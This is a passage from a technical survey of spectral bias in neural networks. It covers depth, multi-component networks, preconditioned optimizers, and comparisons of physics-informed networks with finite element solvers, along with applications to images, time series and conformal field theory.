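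That last refinement addresses the main drawback of Fourier features, which is that someone must choose the frequencies before training. If s is too small, fine detail is missing and learning it is as slow as before. If s is too large, the network fits neighbouring samples independently, including their noise. Assuming the network fits all frequencies up to s, setting s = 30 gives about as many modes as the best network fitted in the test with a thousand noisy samples, where noise added only 0.0016 to the mean squared error. With s = 1,000, it would fit about 640 modes, and the same noise would add 0.053. Fitting a target that is smooth in most places and sharp in one still requires the high frequencies, which let the network fit noise everywhere.

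### What depth adds

A deep network can create high frequencies without having them in its inputs. Take the tent function

T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval [0, 1]. Applying T twice gives two tents, because the first application sweeps through the whole interval once upwards and once downwards. Each further application doubles the number. Ten layers with two neurons each produce 512 tents, while a network with one hidden layer needs a neuron for each of the 1,023 kinks between them. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks*, uses functions of this kind to prove that some deep, narrow networks have no good shallow approximation unless the shallow network is exponentially larger.

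Depth also avoids most of the rounding problem here. The Gram matrix of 1,023 evenly spaced ReLUs has a condition number of about 4 × 10¹². In the deep version, no weight exceeds 4 in absolute value, and each layer at most doubles the previous layer's rounding error. After ten layers, the error in single precision is of order 10⁻⁴. This error grows in proportion to the frequency rather than to its fourth power.

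Yet Bietti and Bach (2021), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove that very wide deep ReLU networks have the same rate of eigenvalue decay as shallow ones if their weights barely move from random starting values. To see why, take two inputs of length one at an angle θ. A very wide layer of random ReLUs, suitably scaled, changes the cosine of the angle between them from cos θ to

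cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π,

which is about cos θ + θ³/(3π) when θ is small. On a circle, θ is the absolute distance between two points, so the θ³ term has a jump in its third derivative where the points meet. This jump makes the eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴ when only the output weights learn. After L layers the coefficient of θ³ is about L times as large, but the power is still three. When all the layers learn, the leading term is θ itself and the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², again at any depth.

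The two results concern different weights. Telgarsky's layers each fold the interval exactly in half, which doubles the distance between nearby points. Random layers shrink a small angle slightly, from θ to about θ − θ²/(3π). A deep network benefits from folding only if training moves its weights far from their random start or someone designs the layers to fold. This agrees with Basri and colleagues' experiments, in which learning times for single waves grew at nearly the same rate in deep and shallow networks.

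### Multi-component networks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who explained the shallow network's limits, also designed a deep network to get around them. In *Structured and Balanced Multi-Component and Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2024), they build each layer from several shallow networks, which they call components. The components in a layer share random neurons, whose weights and biases stay fixed, and training adjusts only how each component combines the neurons' outputs. A layer may have several hundred neurons but only about 20 components, and it passes only the components' outputs to the next layer.

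The idea is to give each component a smooth function to fit, and let the layers together produce the fast one. For example,

cos(2mπx) = cos(mπσ(2x)) + cos(mπσ(−2x)) − 1.

(The paper's version of this formula omits the −1.) The first layer computes σ(2x) and σ(−2x), which stretch the right and left halves of the interval [−1, 1]. The next layer then needs only waves of half the original frequency, which have much larger eigenvalues. Several layers can repeat this step, and they can also stretch mainly the regions where the target changes quickly.

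Zhang and colleagues compared these multi-component networks with ordinary fully connected ones of the same depth and with about the same number of trained weights. On an oscillating target with one input, the multi-component network's mean squared error was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundredth of the ordinary network's. With two inputs, its error was about a fiftieth of the ordinary network's. When they doubled the number of trained weights by also training the hidden neurons, the two-input fraction rose to about a fifth, mostly because the larger ordinary network did much better.

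On another target, freezing the hidden neurons halved the error compared with training them. In shallow networks, moving the kinks greatly speeds up the learning of high frequencies, so this result suggests that composing layers can serve the same purpose. The tests show that the multi-component design is better than an ordinary deep network for these targets, but they do not measure the benefit of depth itself, because all the networks were deep.

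The same group also changed the activation in a follow-up, *Fourier Multi-Component and Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They fitted a smooth, rapidly oscillating function in double precision, using networks with six hidden layers. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| activation | fully connected | multi-component |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
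| tanh | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| sine | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Tanh does worse than the ReLU in the fully connected network, as it does in a shallow network, but better than the ReLU in the multi-component network. This fits the reasoning behind the design, because smooth neurons help when each component only has to fit a smooth function.

Sine gave the lowest error in both kinds of network, but on a different target the fully connected network's error with sine ranged from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.07, depending on how many samples each training step used. The multi-component network's error stayed near 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues also found that enlarging the first layer's random weights sped up training when there were enough samples. They advise against enlarging the weights in every layer because this can make training unstable.

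### Optimizers that even out the learning rates

It is also possible to leave the network alone and change the training method. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix M before each step. For fixed neurons, the weights then follow

da/dt = −M⁻¹(Ga − f),

and the eigenvalues of M⁻¹G determine the learning rates. If M equals G, every mode learns at the same rate, and a single full step gives the least-squares solution. When the hidden weights also learn, second-order methods such as Gauss–Newton build a similar matrix from the current derivatives and update it as training proceeds.

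Adam's separate step sizes amount to a diagonal M, which does not account for the overlaps between neurons. In the two-neuron example, the diagonal entries of G are nearly equal, so dividing by them hardly changes the condition number. A full matrix would fix this, but for 100,000 weights it has 10 billion entries and takes 40 gigabytes in single precision. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization*, which develops a second-order method for implicit representations, acknowledges that many researchers still find such methods too computationally demanding to compete with Adam.

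Approximating the full matrix sometimes helps. *RepNN* (2026) tests this in networks that predict rapidly oscillating motion, replacing Adam with SOAP, an optimizer that approximates the curvature of the loss. The test error fell from 0.0149 to 0.0015 for a DeepONet, but only from 0.0277 to 0.0247 for a Fourier neural operator, a drop well within the variation between runs.

The most accurate results come from full second-order methods in double precision. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) used a Gauss–Newton method to train networks on equations from fluid dynamics. For some solutions of a one-dimensional model, their accuracy came close to the limit of double precision, so slow training does not necessarily limit a network's accuracy.

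No optimizer can recover a component of the target that rounding has erased from the gradient. The computed value of Ga − f contains a rounding error of about ελ₁ times the size of the weights, where ε is machine precision and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Preconditioning divides both this error and the useful part of the gradient by λₖ along mode k. For a thousand evenly spaced ReLUs in single precision, the error in the hundredth mode then becomes about 90 times as large as the weights. To avoid this, practical methods usually add a constant to the eigenvalues of M, but modes whose eigenvalues are far below that constant remain slow to learn.

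As in the least-squares tests, higher precision or working with sampled values instead of the Gram matrix only delays the problem, but hat functions avoid it in one dimension.

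## Uses in differential equations, images and physics

People use neural networks to solve differential equations, store images, forecast time series and calculate quantities in physics. These uses show whether trouble with high frequencies matters in practice. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because most of the networks are deep and studies tend to differ in depth, loss and optimizer all at once. Differential equations are the most informative case, because the theory of the Gram matrix applies to them almost unchanged and long-established solvers are a demanding comparison.

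### Two ways to solve an equation with a network

The one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = f on [−1, 1], describes the shape u of a stretched string under a load f, with both ends fixed at given heights. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) solves it in five steps.

1. The network takes a point x and returns a guess for u(x).
2. The software differentiates the network's formula twice to obtain u″(x).
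3. At many sample points, it computes the residual u″ + f, which is zero for the true solution.
4. It averages the squared residuals and adds a penalty for wrong values at the two ends. This sum is the loss.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

The method needs only the equation and no solved examples.

The Deep Ritz method uses energy instead. A loaded string settles into the shape that minimises

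½∫u′(x)² dx − ∫f(x)u(x) dx,

which is the energy stored by stretching minus the work done by the load. The Deep Ritz method takes this energy as its loss. For any curve with the correct end values, the energy exceeds its minimum by ½∫(u′ − v′)² dx, where v is the true solution. Minimising the energy therefore means fitting the slope of the solution, while a PINN fits its second derivative.

### The operator against the network

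Suppose the error in u is a wave of height one with k oscillations. Its slope is proportional to k and its second derivative to k². The Deep Ritz loss squares the slope, so it weights this error by k², while the PINN loss squares the second derivative and weights it by k⁴. The differential operator thus amplifies high frequencies, which works against the network's tendency to suppress them.

He and colleagues worked out which one dominates for fixed, evenly spaced neurons whose activation is ReLU^p, the p-th power of the ReLU. The eigenvalues of these neurons' ordinary Gram matrix fall as k^(−2p−2). Multiplying by the operator's weight gives the eigenvalues for each method. The last row is for finite elements, here splines of degree p on the same grid.

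| method | weight from the operator | eigenvalues | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fitting a function | 1 | k^(−2p−2) | k⁻⁶ | k⁻⁸ |
| Deep Ritz | k² | k^(−2p) | k⁻⁴ | k⁻⁶ |
| PINN | k⁴ | k^(2−2p) | k⁻² | k⁻⁴ |
| finite elements | k² | k² | k² | k² |

The network's bias towards low frequencies remains in every case where the method works. A PINN can't use ordinary ReLUs (p = 1), for which the formula would give no bias, because the second derivative of a ReLU is a spike whose square has no finite integral. It needs smoother neurons, which have a stronger bias that offsets the operator's boost to high frequencies. For example, the second derivative of a cubed ReLU is six times an ordinary ReLU, so apart from the boundary conditions, a PINN with cubed ReLUs is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network fitting the function −f. Likewise, the Deep Ritz method with squared ReLUs amounts to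 fitting the solution's slope with ordinary ReLUs. Both have the k⁻⁴ decay that makes high frequencies hard to fit.

Solving the linear system divides by the eigenvalues, so it amplifies errors in mode k by k^(2p−2) for a PINN and by k^(2p) for Deep Ritz. (The paper's text prints the PINN exponent with the opposite sign.)

Splines have no frequency bias of their own, so finite elements have only the operator's bias, which gives low-frequency waves the smallest eigenvalues. A simple iterative solver therefore removes high-frequency errors quickly and low-frequency errors slowly. Engineers solved this problem decades ago with techniques such as multigrid, which transfers the low-frequency errors to a coarser grid, where each wave spans fewer grid points and the solver removes it quickly. He et al. know of no comparable remedy for random neurons. The matrices for random neurons are also dense,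 because nearly every pair of neurons overlaps, while almost all entries of a finite element matrix are zero.

### Tests on a known solution

To check these predictions, He and colleagues solved the Poisson equation with 400 basis functions and raised the threshold below which the solver discards singular values. The true solution was the sum of two waves of equal height, with angular frequencies 2π and 25π. In the PINN and the Deep Ritz method, the error in the fast wave rose first, followed by the error in the slow wave. With finite elements, both errors stayed low over a wide range of thresholds, and the error in the slow wave rose first. The fourth-power law applies to both the PINN and Deep Ritz because the PINN used cubed ReLUs and Deep Ritz used squared ones. The law implies that these methods should still recover the slow wave at thresholds up to about 24,000 times as high as the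 highest at which they recover the fast one.

Under gradient descent, finite elements and neural networks also reduced errors in opposite orders. With 200 basis functions and a solution of sin(2πx) + sin(10πx), finite elements reduced the error in the fast wave sooner, while both network methods reduced the error in the slow wave sooner. Based on the eigenvalues, the networks need about 5⁴ = 625 times as many steps for the fast wave as for the slow one, while finite elements need about 25 times as many for the slow wave as for the fast one. Finite elements also converged faster overall.

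These are clean tests of the theory because the neurons were fixed and all three methods used the same equation. But they cover only one input, a case that a finite element solver handles easily.

The penalty for wrong end values causes a separate difficulty. In a PINN, the true solution makes both the residual and the penalty zero, so the penalty's strength λ does not change the ideal answer. In the Deep Ritz method it does, because the network can lower the energy by letting the end values drift. At the minimum, the error at each end is proportional to the solution's slope there divided by λ. A faster wave has a steeper slope, so it needs a larger λ, but a larger λ also raises the largest eigenvalues, which makes the system worse conditioned. He and colleagues observed both effects. With 300 neurons and a solution containing a wave of 25 oscillations, the PINN worked for a wide range of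 λ, while Deep Ritz worked only for a limited range. When they specified the slope at the ends instead of the height, the condition entered the energy directly, and Deep Ritz needed no penalty.

In the tests of larger weights, the best fully trained sine network was only about as accurate as the best one with fixed random neurons. That comparison also used a differential equation with a varying coefficient and a solution containing three short bursts of oscillation. The trained network had three times as many adjustable parameters and trained for 20,000 epochs, while the fixed network needed a single linear solve. The size of the initial weights explains much of this. Most of the bursts' energy lies below an angular frequency of roughly 100, and the best fixed network drew its 100 frequencies from about that range, so it had the frequencies it needed without training them.

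### PINNs and finite element solvers

*Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on six problems. The PINNs had one to seven hidden layers, mostly with tanh activations, and trained on a GPU, while the finite element solver ran on a CPU. In the table, "solving" means training the PINN or solving the finite element system, and "evaluating" means computing the finished solution's values at new points.

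| equation | how much faster finite elements solved it | more accurate | faster to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 100 to 1,000 times | finite elements | finite elements |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 10 to 1,000 times | finite elements | PINN |
| Poisson, three dimensions | 10 to 1,000 times | PINN or equal, mostly | PINN |
| Allen–Cahn, one dimension | 10⁵ to 10⁶ times | similar for some PINNs | finite elements |
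| Schrödinger, one dimension | about 100 times | mostly finite elements | finite elements |
| Schrödinger, two dimensions | 100 to 1,000 times | mostly finite elements | finite elements |

The PINN's advantage in evaluation may be partly an artefact. In two dimensions, interpolating the finite element solution took longer than computing it, which Grossmann and colleagues said may be due to inefficient code.

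The Allen–Cahn equation, which models two materials separating, is the problem where spectral bias is most likely to explain the networks' difficulties. Its solution forms patches close to 0 and 1, and a parameter ε sets the width of the narrow transitions between them. At ε = 0.01, networks with 20 neurons per layer failed and all those with 500 succeeded. The initial state contained a wave with eight oscillations, and the networks struggled to learn this state until Grossmann and colleagues trained them on it alone for 7,000 epochs. At ε = 0.001, the transitions are nearly jumps, and no PINN came close to the solution. Finite elements could still solve the problem with a finer grid.

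Spectral bias would produce this failure, because a narrow transition requires high frequencies. Grossmann and colleagues suggest a different but related cause, which is that a PINN uses the second derivative directly, and this may be badly conditioned near a jump. They did not separate the two explanations. Some of the failures have a simpler cause. One of the activations they tried was the ReLU, whose second derivative is zero at every sample point, so the diffusion term in the equation has no effect on a ReLU network's training.

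Spectral bias cannot explain the whole difference in speed, because the PINNs were also slow on very smooth solutions. The one-dimensional Poisson problem had the solution x·e^(−x²), and PINNs that matched the accuracy of finite elements took 100 to 1,000 times as long. In three dimensions, the solution completed half an oscillation in each direction, and the PINNs were at least as accurate as finite elements but took 10 to 1,000 times as long. Much of that time goes to running tens of thousands of training steps, whereas a finite element program solves one sparse linear system.

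Later comparisons gave similar results. Rincón-Cardeño, Pérez-Bernal and colleagues (2025) studied two-dimensional wave scattering in *Benchmarking Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Boundary Element Method*. At comparable accuracy, training a PINN took about a hundred seconds, while the boundary element method, which places unknowns only on the surface of the scattering object, took about a hundredth of a second.

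Researchers have proposed many modified PINNs, but none is best on every task. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, reanalysed a published benchmark of eleven PINN variants on eighteen tasks and found that eight of the variants each won at least one task. If a single cause such as spectral bias explained most failures, the variant that corrects it best should win more consistently. Huang and colleagues list unbalanced residuals, the treatment of boundaries and the networks' bias towards smooth functions as reasons why sharp layers are difficult. They also cite an audit by McGreivy and Hakim, which found that 60 of 76 papers that reported beating a standard solver on fluid problems had compared their method with a weak baseline.

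### Solving the same equation many times

The case for networks is stronger when someone needs thousands of solutions to similar problems. A network can take the problem's parameters as extra inputs, so after one training run, each new solution requires only an evaluation of the network. In *Optimizing Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Solve Multilayered Static Linear Elastic PDEs* (2026), a PINN for a single elastic layer trained in 6.2 minutes and then took 0.0025 seconds per design, compared with 0.47 seconds for finite elements. Counting only running time, including training, the PINN is faster overall after about 800 designs.

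The trade-off between training time and time saved is much worse if the network learns from solved examples, because a conventional solver must first produce them. Huang and colleagues measured this for a Fourier neural operator, a network that learns to map a problem's data to its solution. They used it to compute fluid flow through a porous material. With a thousand training examples, the network saved time only after about 30,000 uses on a 64-by-64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512-by-512 grid. The number rises because the training data limit the network's accuracy, so a conventional solver can match it on a coarse grid, while the network needs more computation on a finer one.

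A DeepONet learns the same kind of map with two networks. The branch network takes the initial state of a system and returns a list of coefficients, and the trunk network returns a basis function for each coefficient. The sum of the basis functions, weighted by the coefficients, is the predicted state at a later time. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, measured how much each network contributes to the error. With about 50 or more basis functions, nearly all of the error came from the branch network.

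To examine the branch further, they replaced the trunk with a fixed basis computed from the training solutions and ordered by how much of the variation each basis function explains. This let them measure the error in each coefficient separately. Frequency here means how rapidly a coefficient changes when the initial state changes, as with the response frequency of an image classifier, and is not directly related to waves in space.

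For two of the equations Heinlein and Taraz studied, the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow water waves and the Burgers equation for steepening flows, coefficients with higher estimated frequencies had larger errors. This fits spectral bias, but those coefficients also explain less of the variation, so they have less weight in the loss. Heinlein and Taraz separated the two influences with artificial data. When all coefficients had almost equal weight, the network learned the low-frequency ones better, whatever their order. When they gave some high-frequency coefficients much more weight, the network eventually learned those too.

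Frequency does not explain some other results. For the advection–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads, the estimated frequencies varied little and the network overfitted all the coefficients about equally. In the water-wave problem, ordinary gradient descent learned only the first ten or so coefficients, while Adam learned about thirty on the same targets. Giving each coefficient its own branch network lowered the training error but slightly raised the error on new initial states. A DeepONet's errors therefore depend on the weighting of the loss, the optimizer and the sharing of neurons, as well as on spectral bias.

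### Images and 3D scenes

An image 512 pixels wide can contain up to 256 oscillations across its width, and a network that stores the image has to learn them from the pixel coordinates. In the linear F-principle model with two inputs, learning time grows as the third power of the frequency if the hidden layer is trained and as the fifth power if it is fixed. The finest detail should therefore take about 17 million times as long to learn as a wave with one oscillation if the hidden layer is trained, and about a trillion times as long if it is fixed. Adding layers does not change these powers unless the weights move far from their initial values. Ordinary ReLU networks produce blurred images, as expected from these estimates.

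Fourier features sharpen the image by changing the network's inputs, while the loss, the optimizer and the later layers stay the same. This is closer to a controlled experiment than most applications are, and it is evidence that spectral bias causes the blur.

Networks store 3D scenes in a similar way, taking a position in space, often with a viewing direction, and returning colour and opacity. With three position inputs, the same model gives a fourth-power law when the hidden layer trains, so the factor of 17 million becomes about 4 billion. The training data are usually photographs, in which each pixel depends on everything along its line of sight. Many different scenes can produce nearly the same photographs, so blur in a 3D scene may come from missing information as well as from the network.

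### Time series

Forecasting models often predict slow trends better than rapid fluctuations. Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *FreIE*, tested ten models on measurements from an electricity transformer and split the forecast errors by frequency. Nine of the models had larger errors in the upper half of the frequency range than in the lowest tenth. The researchers conclude that spectral bias is nearly universal in such models.

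Their table is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it gives final forecast errors, not the order in which the models learned each frequency. If the rapid fluctuations are mostly noise, no model can forecast them, whatever its bias. TimesNet, the one exception, had by far the smallest high-frequency error, but several other models forecast better overall.

One of the nine models, DLinear, is linear and has no activation function, so the smoothness of its neurons cannot be the cause of its spectral bias, but the data may be. Gradient descent on a linear model learns fastest along the patterns that vary most in the inputs, and in many time series these are slow trends. This agrees with Combette and colleagues, who view spectral bias as a preference for the principal modes of the data. Sun and colleagues also tried a wave-shaped activation that reduces the bias in two-layer networks. In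 a recurrent network, it helped on some artificial series but made almost no difference on more complicated ones.

A model's design can also create a bias before any neuron correlations matter. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied models pretrained on many kinds of time series, which often group consecutive values into patches and convert each patch into one list of numbers. They tested two versions of one model, Chronos-Bolt, on the sum of a slow and a fast wave. The version with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while the version that used single values captured much more of it.

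Yu and colleagues explain in two stages why forecasting models that read long patches of a time series favour low frequencies. First, a randomly initialised network maps slow and fast patches to nearly perpendicular directions. The later layers then learn to attend mainly to the slow direction, probably because slow patterns dominate most training data. Single values have no frequency, so they don't separate into slow and fast directions. Yu and colleagues proved the first stage for random weights and support the second with measurements from trained models. A preference for low frequencies usually helps on standard forecasting benchmarks, but it can hurt on chaotic systems, where small, rapid changes affect the whole future course.

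### When smoothness is the right guess

In some problems, the preference for smooth functions supplies information that the equations lack. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, used it in conformal field theory, which describes systems that look the same at every scale, such as a magnet at its critical temperature. They wanted to compute correlators, functions that describe how fluctuations at different points are related. When all the points lie on a line, a correlator of four identical quantities reduces to a function G(z) for z between 0 and 1, with

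G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) · G(1 − z),

where Δ is a known number that depends on the quantity. This crossing equation links the two halves of the interval but leaves infinitely many solutions.

Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks, with two or three hidden layers, to satisfy the crossing equation. They also gave the networks the function's behaviour near zero and its value at one point. In theories with known answers, the networks reproduced the physical correlator to within a few per cent after minutes of training on a laptop. For the three-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of magnets with no known exact solution, the results agreed well with independent numerical calculations.

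They attribute this success to spectral bias. As in the linear F-principle model, training should pick a function with little high-frequency content from all those that satisfy the conditions. Activations with faster eigendecay should therefore work better here, although they do worse on narrow peaks. Ghosh and colleagues did get better results with tanh and a smoothed ReLU than with the ReLU.

The explanation also requires the physical correlators to be unusually smooth, which no one has proved. Ghosh and colleagues compared one correlator with four altered versions that satisfied the same conditions. By one measure of roughness, the physical function was the smoothest of the five, at 0.180 against 0.187 for the next smoothest. By another measure, an altered version was slightly smoother, at 2.04 against 2.27. In a few examples, sums of polynomials with suppressed high-order terms also recovered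 the correlators without a network, which further supports the explanation. This worked only with a suitable strength of suppression, which is hard to choose without knowing the answer.
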